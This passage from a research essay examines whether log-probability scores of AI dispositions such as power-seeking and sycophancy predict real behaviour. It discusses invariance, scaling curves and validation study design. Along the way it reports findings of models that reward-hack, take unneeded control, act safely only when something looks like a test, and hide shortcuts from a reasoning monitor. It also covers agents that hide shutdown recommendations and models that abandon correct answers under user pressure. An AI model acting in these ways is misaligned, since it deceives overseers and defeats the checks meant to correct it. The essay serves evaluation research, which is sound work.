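Score and text also seem to move together for time preference. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, steered a 4B Qwen model between short-term and long-term thinking. Their forced-choice score rose from 0.17 to 1.39, which multiplied the odds of the long-term option over the short-term one by about 3.4. The free text changed from dealing with urgent problems to planning strategy, but its quality dropped at slightly higher steering strength. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence for control suggestive, and it covers a single model.

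### Training in one setting and behavior in another

Developers change dispositions mostly by training rather than steering, and training can alter behavior far beyond its examples. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to exploit flaws in how a task measures success, using only tasks where this did minor harm. Afterward, the models successfully exploited such flaws 78% of the time in tasks where this did serious harm, up from 28%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes it easier for the behavior to spread from one to another.

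But the effects of safety training can fail to carry over from chat to agentic work, as in the finding that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite. Suppose that after such training a model chooses the power-seeking option on 5% of test items, down from 60%, but still takes unneeded control in 38% of agent runs, down from 40%. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the training had nearly solved the problem. More chat questions wouldn't reveal the error, because the score would be accurate for chat.

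A model can learn such a boundary from the way its training examples differ. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely when a situation resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled real use. Because the researchers built this loophole deliberately, the result shows that training can produce the split but doesn't show how often ordinary training does.

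Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that common ways of training agents give them a reason to learn it. In Baum's analysis, an agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule pays if

extra reward > probability of detection × penalty

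Suppose breaking a rule brings an extra reward of 2 and getting caught carries a penalty of 10. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 3, so obeying the rule earns more reward. If the agent gets better at avoiding detection and the monitor catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 1. Training then favors breaking the rule, so more training can make the agent less safe.

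Baum argues that separate alignment training may not fix this, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. A short question about accepting control of a company's servers probably looks more like alignment training than like a task. If Baum is right, alignment training would improve the score on such questions while the agent's conduct during tasks stayed the same or got worse. The argument is theoretical, but Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in Mythos 5.

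Training can also move different measures in unrelated directions, as instruction tuning did with the questionnaires and reply probabilities that Song and colleagues compared.

### Training on the indicator itself

Training can act directly on an indicator, like a match held under a thermometer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run not used for any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid some of the penalty if it stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

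Over the run, the frequency of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted shortcut-related words would have shown a large improvement.

If shortcuts as a whole rose by 26%, then by a rough estimate unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10% (1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 ≈ 0.90).

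In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Penalizing the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that it also caused the rise in shortcuts, which may have come from the rest of the training.

These figures show that an indicator can improve substantially while the behavior gets worse, once training rewards the indicator itself. The indicator in this case was the wording of the model's reasoning, not a likelihood-based score, so we can't infer from the figures how quickly such a score would fail under similar pressure.

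Likelihood-based scores are especially easy to optimize in this way, because ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the answers in the training data. If a developer trains a model to answer "B" on the power-seeking item, training directly increases log P(B), which is part of the score. A better score on that item afterward would therefore provide no evidence about the servers. The same concern applies more weakly to new items in the same template, because the model may have learned how to answer items of that kind. A developer has better evidence if the score improves after training on other material, because that training didn't act on the score directly.

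### Which dispositions pass the test so far

The link between score and behavior is best supported for agreement with a user's stated opinions, where one fixed intervention moved both the score and free replies in both directions, though only in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering can weaken refusal in free text but has not clearly strengthened it. The link fails for hallucination, and the evidence on corrigibility conflicts. Time preference looks promising, but the change in free text has not been measured numerically.

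For survival instinct, wealth-seeking and coordination with other AIs, the shifts in free text were small and came from different vectors than the shifts in the scores. None of the four steering studies measured how steered models behave as agents. To test whether power-seeking behavior moves with the score, researchers would have to steer or train a model on one kind of material, then measure both its answers to held-out items and how often it takes control that its task doesn't require.

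## Does a smooth log-probability curve show that a disposition changes smoothly?

Researchers often plot likelihood-based scores against model size. If the scores for power-seeking rise smoothly, a developer may conclude that the next, larger model will seek power only slightly more than the last one. This reasoning is based on a well-known argument about abilities.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it, at a size that nobody could predict from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Take an addition problem with a five-digit answer, and let *p* be the probability that the model gets any one digit right. If the digits are independent, then

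P(whole answer right) = *p*⁵

Suppose *p* is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in three increasingly large models. The average number of correct digits rises evenly, from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5, but the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct answer therefore shows a jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four models of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly at larger sizes. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the correct option is the most probable, and the other only for an exact match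 with the target text.

They don't claim that every jump is an artifact, and later work found some that remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested saved versions of models from different points in training on two multiple-choice exams. Both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer improved markedly only after the models' prediction error on ordinary text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add, changing only the random seed, and scored them with a continuous measure of error, but the results still fell into separate clusters. A continuous score can therefore show a jump when there is one, so a smooth log-probability curve is a real finding about the model's probabilities.

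### The premise that dispositions need

A version of the argument for dispositions could run like this:

1. A count of the items on which the telltale answer is the likelier one can make a gradual change look sudden.
2. The log-probability of the telltale answer changes smoothly as models get larger.
3. **This log-probability measures the same disposition, on the same scale, at every model size.**
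4. The disposition therefore changes smoothly as models get larger.

The argument fails without the premise in bold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo hardly needed it, because being able to add means getting the digits right. But choosing "A" on a lettered item is only an indicator of power-seeking, and the relation between an indicator and a disposition can change as models get larger.

Psychologists call this premise measurement invariance. It is the condition that a score means the same thing in every group that researchers compare. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formal definition, in which a measure *X* of a trait *W* is invariant if

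F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

for every score *x*, trait level *w* and group *v*, where F is the distribution of scores. Once we know how strong the trait is, knowing the group tells us nothing more about the score. In *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences in Life Satisfaction?*, a study of a Dutch national sample, this means that two equally satisfied people should tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. For our purposes, the groups are model sizes.

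In the simplest case, a score depends on a disposition in a straight line:

score = τ + λ × disposition + noise

Here τ is the score of a model with a disposition of zero, and λ is how much the score changes when the disposition increases by 1. Comparing average scores between sizes requires both numbers to be the same at every size, a condition psychologists call scalar invariance. Suppose a small and a large model both have a disposition of 1. If τ is −2 and λ is 1 for the small model, it scores −1. If τ is 0 and λ is 2 for the large one, it scores +2. If both numbers change gradually across the sizes in between, the curve will rise smoothly by 3 without any change in the disposition. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that direct comparisons between groups can't be interpreted until someone has demonstrated this invariance.

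### Why invariance is in doubt

A smooth curve may not show that a disposition changes smoothly, partly because the gap between the score and the written answer also changes with model size. In the Llama 2 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the two matched far more often in the largest model than in the smallest.

Instruction-tuned models also give more extreme probabilities as they get larger. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined cases where a model gave substantial probability to the right answer but began with a wrong token. In instruction-tuned models, the probability of that wrong token rose steadily with size. In base models it stayed near 0.30, ranging from 0.26 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.33 in a 70-billion-parameter one. A larger instruction-tuned model may therefore have higher log-odds on a power-seeking item because its probabilities are more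 extreme on every item, which corresponds to a larger λ.

Social desirability could push scores in the other direction. Contreras cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models shifted their questionnaire answers toward the approved end of the scale as they saw more items, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. More capable models shifted more. If the same shift occurs on self-report items about power, larger models will score lower than smaller ones even if they are equally disposed to seek power.

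A score can also combine two properties that change with size in different ways. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters questions with one true and one false option, then added a statement in favor of the false one. A model gives in if

push toward the false option > initial preference for the true one

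where both sides are measured in log-odds. In base models, the rate of giving in showed no clear relation to size, so a tester who saw only this rate would think that size made no difference. But from the smallest to the largest base model of a family, the initial preference for the truth typically grew by 2.88, while the push had slightly more effect, by 0.85. The larger model leaned more toward the truth after the push in 81% of comparisons. Instruction-tuned models gained more initial preference with size, 7.68, and the push moved them less.

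The same study shows why log-odds are a doubtful unit for comparing models. Initial preferences varied 3.9 times as much across questions in instruction-tuned models as in base models. In raw log-odds, a push seemed to move the instruction-tuned models further. But after De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by the spread of that model's preferences, they could no longer detect a difference.

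These problems are probably smaller for base models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that training a model as an assistant multiplied the lead of its most likely answer by about two to twenty, while size added little to the lead in base models. Their prompts asked for a single letter and ended with "Answer:", and for 11 of the 13 model versions, the most likely letter matched the letter the model wrote at least 98.5% of the time. A curve that covers only base models in this format is easier to defend than one that covers chat models, though it is less informative about the models people use.

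Researchers can test for invariance by matching models on their overall score and checking whether they still answer particular items differently. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) did this for a safety benchmark and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score differed on 13 of 398 items. Most of these differences disappeared when the models were matched on narrower scores, such as one for a single type of harm. The same check flagged no items between closed and open-weight models, although their average scores were 0.776 and 0.507, so a large difference in averages is compatible with invariance. Developers could run this check on small and large models before plotting a curve.

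### The sycophancy curve

The best-known curve of this kind comes from Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which also introduced the Advanced AI Risk questions. In its sycophancy test, a user gives a short biography that reveals their view of a claim, for example one about language technology research, then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. The researchers tested Anthropic models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user rose with size and exceeded 90% in the largest models on questions about philosophy and language research. Agreement was about as high in base models as in models Anthropic had trained further on human ratings.

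In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance, and larger ones agreed no more than smaller ones. Davinci agreed 53.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.2% to 56.4%), and the newer davinci-002 agreed 53.5% of the time. An OpenAI researcher later ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%. Of the OpenAI models nostalgebraist tested, only two later ones with instruction training were clearly sycophantic.

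Ethan Perez, the lead author of the original study, asked whether the two analyses had used different statistics. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the answer that matched the user's view, while Perez and colleagues had counted the items on which that answer was more likely. Perez suspected that a base model might favor the user's answer on many items, but only slightly, because it is trained to spread probability over everything people might write.

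The choice of statistic doesn't explain the disagreement, because the results for OpenAI's models barely changed when nostalgebraist counted items in the same way as the original study. The explanation was plausible, because the original curve could have risen steeply while the average probability of agreeing hardly moved, as in the metric-artifact argument. For example, if the log-odds of agreeing average 0.38 across items, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model favors the user's answer on 90% of items, but the average probability is only 59%.

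Another reader noticed that the original prompts started the model's answer with "I believe the best answer is", while nostalgebraist's went straight to the option letter. Adding the missing words changed the scores only slightly, raising davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowering davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%. A third suggestion was that Anthropic's supposed base models had already been trained to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said the study had used no such training.

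The rising curve also appears in models from outside Anthropic. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) put the same kinds of questions to Google's PaLM base models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. They suggest in a footnote that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. This would be a failure of invariance, because a small model that can't connect the biography to the right letter will score about 50% however much it is inclined to agree.

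Skill at finding the option that agrees with the user can't be the only cause, since base GPT-4 surely had that skill and still agreed only 56.7% of the time. Differences in training text are another possible cause. Perez and colleagues note that online discussions are often between people with similar views. A model trained on more of these discussions may expect more agreement.

Yao and colleagues offer a more general reason why studies of sycophancy disagree. They distinguish agreement with a claim in the prompt, which they found in every base model, from abandoning an answer when the user objects, which appeared mainly after training as an assistant. This distinction helps explain other disputes in the field, but not the one between Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist, who measured the same behavior with the same questions. That dispute remains unresolved, and it shows that a smooth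 rise in one company's models is not a general effect of size. Size doesn't reliably predict whether models abandon their answers, either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, challenged models' answers and found that sycophancy increased with size in Alibaba's Qwen models but not in Llama 2.

### From log-likelihood to a choice

Even for abilities, a smooth log-probability doesn't make the final result predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step in five families of models. For each question, it measures how closely the result of each step correlates with the computing power used in training. The table gives the approximate share of questions on one science exam that had a rank correlation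 above 0.75.

| Step | Questions with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 90% |
| Its share among the listed options | 40% |
| Brier score (squared error of the shares) | About 40% |
| Accuracy (correct answer is the likeliest) | Lower still |

Turning a log-probability into a probability keeps the models in the same order, so that step doesn't change the correlation. The correlation drops sharply when the wrong options enter the calculation. A model that gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4 is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other options, but wrong if it all falls on one of them. The probability of a given wrong option can vary by orders of magnitude between models that give the correct answer the same probability. The Brier score is continuous, but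 using it didn't restore the correlation.

The same arithmetic applies to items with no correct answer, because the telltale option's share or log-odds also depends on the alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together as computing power increases. A smooth rise in the log-probability of "A" on the power-seeking item may therefore only mean that larger models are more likely to answer with a letter. Suppose a small model gives 0.02 to "A" and 0.01 to "B", and a large one gives 0.40 to "A" and 0.50 to "B". The log-probability of "A" climbs from −3.91 to −0.92, but its share between the two letters falls from 67% to 44%. The larger model seems much more inclined to accept control of the servers if we compare log-probabilities, but less inclined if we compare shares.

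The log-probabilities of correct answers closely follow computing power because better prediction of text tends to make correct answers more probable. We have no comparable reason to expect a steady trend in the probability of accepting the servers. The log-probability was the most predictable number in the calculation, but it was also the least directly related to the model's choice.

### From a gentle slope to a sudden risk

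A smooth curve supports only the claim that the probability of certain fixed answers, in a certain template, changed gradually over the model sizes tested. If someone reports a sudden jump in the number of items on which a model prefers power, a smooth curve suggests that many items were close to the halfway point and crossed it together. It doesn't show whether harm will increase gradually, even if the score measures the right probability.

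Suppose an agent makes 200 independent decisions a day, and the probability of a harmful act at each one rises tenfold with each new model.

| Harmful acts per decision | Log-probability | Chance of at least one in 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.21 | 2% |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 18% |
| 1% | −4.61 | 87% |
| 10% | −2.30 | Over 99.9% |

The log-probability rises in equal steps of 2.30, which form a straight line on a plot. But when one of those steps takes the probability per decision from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one harmful act during the day rises from 18% to 87%. A developer looking at the curve would see only another ordinary step.

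This reverses the arithmetic of the five-digit sum, since a correct sum needs every digit to be right and a harmful day needs only one wrong decision. For arithmetic, we can say that the all-or-nothing metric hides gradual progress. For an agent that can delete a company's database, we care about whether a harmful act occurs at all, so the jump is not an artifact. Jones and colleagues dealt with the same kind of accumulation over many users' queries.

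Log-probabilities still have an advantage here because they show early increases clearly. On a plot of average probability, the step from 0.1% to 1% would be less than one percentage point and easy to miss. To estimate the risk from this probability, though, the developer has to know how many decisions the agent makes and how they depend on each other. If the 1% came from one day in a hundred on which every decision was harmful, the chance of a harmful day would be 1% instead of 87%.

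An agent's behavior can also jump because of how the software picks tokens. If the software always picks the most likely token, and "accept" and "decline" are the two leading candidates, raising the log-odds of accepting from −0.1 to +0.1 switches the agent from never accepting the servers to always accepting them.

A smooth average can also hide jumps in the probabilities on individual items. If the probability of the power-seeking answer jumps from 1% to 99% on each of 100 items, but at a different model size for each, the average rises steadily. A company whose situation resembles one of these items could not tell from the average that the probability on that item is about to jump.

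## How can such a score be checked against behavior?

To check a likelihood-based score, researchers have to measure the score and the behavior in the same models and see whether the two correlate. Sycophancy is a good disposition to start with because it is common enough to observe, and on factual questions a tester knows when a model is wrong to agree. Researchers have already tried most of the steps such a study needs, though on different models and for different purposes.

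### A validation study for sycophancy

The study needs a definition that someone can apply to a transcript. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model collapses when it asserts the user's false belief as a general truth in its own voice. *SPINE* counts a collapse as sycophancy only if the model first stated the correct position, which separates yielding from ignorance. On questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to state the correct position at the start 2% of the time, and one 7B Olmo model failed 37% of the time. The study also needs separate definitions and scores for flattery and for backing down when a user merely asks "Are you sure?", because Huang and Zhang found that yielding to an opinion and yielding to a challenge were almost unrelated.

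The researchers then collect items from several sources, such as people, two language models and real users' messages, and compute a separate score for each source. If a model is sycophantic only on items from one source, the score may reflect how that source writes. Every item should come in several paraphrases, in both option orders, and in a version where the user gives no opinion. Suppose a model's log-odds of agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia are −4 when the user gives no opinion and −1 when the user claims to be sure of it. The probability of agreeing rises from 2% to 27%, and the difference of 3 in log-odds measures the user's influence separately from the model's ignorance of geography.

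Researchers can score each item from the probabilities of the option letters, score it again from written replies to the same question without options, and compare both scores with the model's behavior. If only the score from written replies predicts behavior, the problem is in the probabilities or the lettered format. If neither score does, the problem is more likely to be in the questions.

Tang and colleagues then observed the same models in long conversations, with another language model playing a persistent but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Each turn, the simulated user made a new argument in response to the tested model's last reply. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the tested model's replies. The table shows the share of 100 false-premise questions on which each model had collapsed, including the few where it was ignorant from the start.

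| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

A five-turn test would have greatly underestimated how often every model gives in, but it would have ranked the four models correctly. The ranking also holds when the early collapses are removed from the 25-turn figures. Of the conversations that got through the first five turns, 94%, 84%, 55% and 53% collapsed later, with the models in the same order. This is encouraging for short tests, though it covers only four models, and the first five turns resemble the later ones much more than a lettered question does.

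When Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they found that it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analyzed. A score that measures only whether a model knows the right answer would therefore miss much of this behavior.

The researchers could have a user insist to a coding agent that a failing program works, and count how often the agent reports success. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested part of this setup, with rounds of feedback but no tools. Six older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a simulated user then contradicted each verdict. The models abandoned a correct verdict in 13% to 27.5% of cases. The correlation between how readily a model had called reviews genuine at the start and how often it abandoned correct verdicts was −.16. With only six models, the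 95% confidence interval runs from about −.86 to .75, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

Jittham's figures also aren't fully consistent. OpenAI's o3 changed 18% of its verdicts from right to wrong and 6.5% from wrong to right, which should have lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, but the reported drop is 7 points. Different first answers in the two conditions could explain this.

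Finally, the researchers correlate scores with behavior on models that were not used to design the score. They choose the template and the scoring formula on one group of models and publish their prediction before they test the rest. All models from one developer belong in the same group, since they often share data and training methods. The score should also predict behavior better than a simpler measure, such as model size. To interpret a low correlation, the researchers need to know how reliable both measures are. They can then use Spearman's formula to calculate how much noise alone would lower the correlation.

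### A table of traits against methods

Even a high correlation between a sycophancy score and sycophantic behavior can mislead, because a general property such as better training could improve both. To address this, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. In the invented tables below, researchers measured sycophancy and power-seeking in many models, both from letter probabilities (the score) and from what the models do at work (conduct). Correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

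The scores in this table pass:

| | Sycophancy score | Power-seeking score | Sycophancy in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score | .16 | | |
| Sycophancy in conduct | **.56** | 0 | |
| Power-seeking in conduct | 0 | **.56** | .25 |

The scores in this one fail:

| | Sycophancy score | Power-seeking score | Sycophancy in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score | .64 | | |
| Sycophancy in conduct | **.16** | 0 | |
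| Power-seeking in conduct | 0 | **.16** | .25 |

In the first table, each score correlates with the matching behavior at .56, well above the correlations between different traits measured in the same way (.16 and .25). In the second table, the two scores correlate with each other at .64 but with the matching behavior at only .16, so they mostly measure how a model handles lettered questions. Researchers who measured only sycophancy would have found the .16 correlation but couldn't have told whether it was low because of noise or the question format.

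The comparison works best for traits that we have no reason to expect together. If sycophantic models really did seek more power, a high correlation between the sycophancy and power-seeking scores could be accurate, but the two behaviors should then correlate as well.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For example, a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-text refusal tests. The most commonly reported score on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with tests of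 reasoning than with other tests of bias.

Some benchmarks captured the pattern their designers intended. Models with higher scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal. Desai and colleagues used written outputs, so they didn't test likelihood-based scores. In their results, free-text tests with AI judges formed the clearest group, so two measures of conduct may agree mainly because an AI judge graded both.

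### The latent factor model

A table with many traits and methods is hard to read by eye. A latent factor model summarizes it by assuming that a few unobserved properties, called factors, produce all the scores. Kearns gives the basic equation:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* lists one model's observed scores, *f* lists its values on the factors, and *e* contains the errors. The matrix *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. Two sycophancy measures show convergent validity if both have positive loadings on the same factor. They show discriminant validity if a measure of something else, such as power-seeking, has a lower loading on that factor.

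Both invented tables follow from such a model. In the first table,

sycophancy score = 0.7 × sycophancy + 0.4 × letter format + error

sycophancy in conduct = 0.8 × sycophancy + 0.5 × grading method + error

and power-seeking has the same loadings on its own factor and on the two methods. If the factors are unrelated and every quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two measures is the sum of the products of their loadings on the factors they share. The sycophancy score and sycophancy in conduct therefore correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 = .56. In the second table, each score has a loading of only 0.2 on its trait and 0.8 on the letter format. This gives 0.2 × 0.8 = .16 for the score and the matching conduct, and 0.8 × 0.8 = .64 for the two scores.

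Kearns applied the method to abilities, with the results of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks. The most likely option letter counted as each model's answer. In the basic model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it rose with model size, so it may have measured size more than any ability. Kearns's alternative lets size affect the factors directly:

*B* = *L*[*w* log *n*] + *E*

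The matrix *B* contains all the models' scores, *n* contains their parameter counts, *w* is the effect of size on each factor, and *E* contains the errors. Kearns also put the scores on a logistic scale because accuracy levels off near 100%. The two largest factors then accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

Kearns concludes that including size showed that the dominant factor was an illusion. But a version with the logistic scale and no size term gave almost the same split of variance (41% and 37%), so the dominant factor probably disappeared mainly because of the change of scale. When Kearns used the factors to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis, the average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method. Chance could easily explain this difference (*p* = .64).

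None of the tasks concerned safety, and Kearns recommends extending the method to tests that do. Such an extension should include model size or general ability from the start, because a factor labeled "sycophancy" could otherwise reflect size. Specifying in advance which scores may depend on which factors would also be a stricter test than inferring this from the data, as Kearns did.

### Measuring the behavior itself

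A score can look invalid just because behavior was measured poorly. Counting collapses works for questions with correct answers, but people also ask AI models about relationships and moral dilemmas. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for such conversations in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. People read a conversation and then use the questionnaire to rate the chatbot, so the ratings don't depend on what the chatbot reports about itself.

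In three studies, 877 people each read one conversation and rated the chatbot. Rehani and colleagues started with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (such as supporting the user's viewpoint), obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery), and excitement about the conversation. The eight statements had a Cronbach's alpha of .86 in the second study and .83 in the third.

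To test the scale, the researchers used chatbots instructed either to flatter users or to challenge them. The average ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.32 standard deviations in the second study and 1.57 in the third. Three language models then rated 838 conversations on the same scale, and the differences were 4.47 to 5.09 standard deviations.

These gaps are large partly because the chatbots had opposite instructions, so they don't show that the scale can separate two ordinary assistants. The larger gaps from AI raters don't show that those raters are more accurate, since the gap also grows when ratings vary less within each group. Each AI rater scored every conversation only once, so the stability of its ratings is unknown.

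The scale may also count warmth as sycophancy. Overall sycophancy ratings rose with perceived empathy (correlations of .32 and .24), but obsequiousness ratings were not significantly correlated with it. A validation study should therefore report the three groups separately. It should also include questions with correct answers, because the scale doesn't measure whether the user was right.

Collecting realistic conversations takes a lot of work, which Anthropic's tool Bloom automates (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A language model analyzes a description of the behavior, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and simulates the user and any tools in a conversation with the tested model. A judge model then scores the behavior from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The researchers compared 16 models on four behaviors, including self-preservation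 and "delusional sycophancy".

For nine of ten quirks, Bloom distinguished models instructed to show the quirk from the same models without the instruction. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. On 40 transcripts, scores from Claude Opus 4.1 as judge had a rank correlation of .86 with human scores.

The results depended heavily on which model played the user. For one quirk, the gap between the instructed and ordinary models was one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six when other models did. Researchers who validate a score with Bloom should therefore fix the simulated user and the judge before they see any results. The simulated user tries to bring out the behavior and can stop once it succeeds, so the elicitation rate measures how easily a determined tester can produce the behavior, not how often it occurs in normal use.

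### Changing one feature of the situation at a time

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an agent's behavior changes with its situation instead of how often it misbehaves overall. Suppose an agent hides a message that recommends shutting it down. It may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the tester may have found a scenario in which it would hide almost any message. If the tester removes the threat and leaves everything else the same, the agent should hide the message less often in the first case and about as often in the second.

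The researchers varied 12 features in 11 simulated environments, most of them workplaces. The features included whether the agent's goals conflict with people's, whether anyone will review its actions, and the date. They ran 23 models a total of 628,653 times and estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic formula:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* + *c*₁ + … + *c*₁₂)))

The number *b* depends on the model and the environment, and each *c* is the amount that one feature adds to the log-odds. A feature that adds 0.69 therefore doubles the odds.

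Giving the agent a goal or creating a goal conflict increased unsanctioned behavior in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect, as the researchers had expected. Whether the action could achieve its aim had little effect. This is some evidence that consequences didn't strongly drive the models' behavior, but the scenarios often mentioned this feature only subtly, so the models may have overlooked it. Some models also showed evaluation awareness, so the effects may differ in real use.

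A researcher could vary whether a user states an opinion, claims expertise or sounds upset. They would then compare how much each change raises the log-odds that the model agrees with the user, both on a lettered item and in a long conversation. This method suits likelihood-based scores because they also use log-odds. If a claim of expertise adds 2 to the log-odds on the item but nothing in conversations, the score fails the check for that feature. The method yields several comparisons per model, while a correlation between models gets only one data point from each. It would show whether the score predicts when a particular model gives in to the user, but not whether the score ranks models correctly.

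### Costs and limits

Researchers have few independent models to compare. Desai and colleagues used 53 models from 31 families, and Contreras used 25 models from 17 developers. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of .5 has a 95% confidence interval from about .13 to .75. Narrowing that interval to about .15 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 100 independent models.

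Missing log-probabilities further reduce the number of models that can be tested. Contreras could get them for only seven of the 25 models. With seven models, the same interval would run from about −.41 to .91. Outside researchers can use open-weight models instead, but the result may not hold for the closed models that most people use. Developers can run the study on their own models, but these are seldom independent of one another.

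AI judges make errors that can hide real differences. In Tang and colleagues' study, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 88% of a sample of 100 replies. Suppose a judge misses 10% of collapses and wrongly reports a collapse in 10% of the other replies. Two models with true collapse rates of 2% and 10% would appear to have rates of 11.6% and 18%. Errors that depend on style are worse, because they can change the models' ranking. In Contreras's data, AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for human ratings. People should grade a sample of replies from every model so researchers can estimate the judge's errors for each model.

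Some behavior is too rare to correlate with a score. In their first scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned actions at all, so they changed the scenarios until such actions appeared. Changing scenarios this way can produce false findings. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until the agent misbehaves, and they succeed partly by luck. If they then remove the threat, the rate of misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat made no difference, because the same luck is unlikely to recur. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

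Graded measures also help with rare behavior. Tang and colleagues rated from 0 to 4 how firmly each reply held to the correct position, so two models that never collapse can still get different ratings. Power-seeking has no obvious scale like this, which is another reason to start with sycophancy.

### Cheap scores as a first screen

Tang and colleagues used 200 questions, half with false premises and half based on stereotypes. A full-length conversation takes 25 replies from the tested model, 25 judgments and 24 messages from the simulated user, so a full test of one model takes up to 14,800 calls to a language model. A likelihood-based score on 200 two-option items in both orders takes 400 runs. A developer who saves hundreds of versions of a model during training could realistically compute the score for every version, but could run the long test on only some of them.

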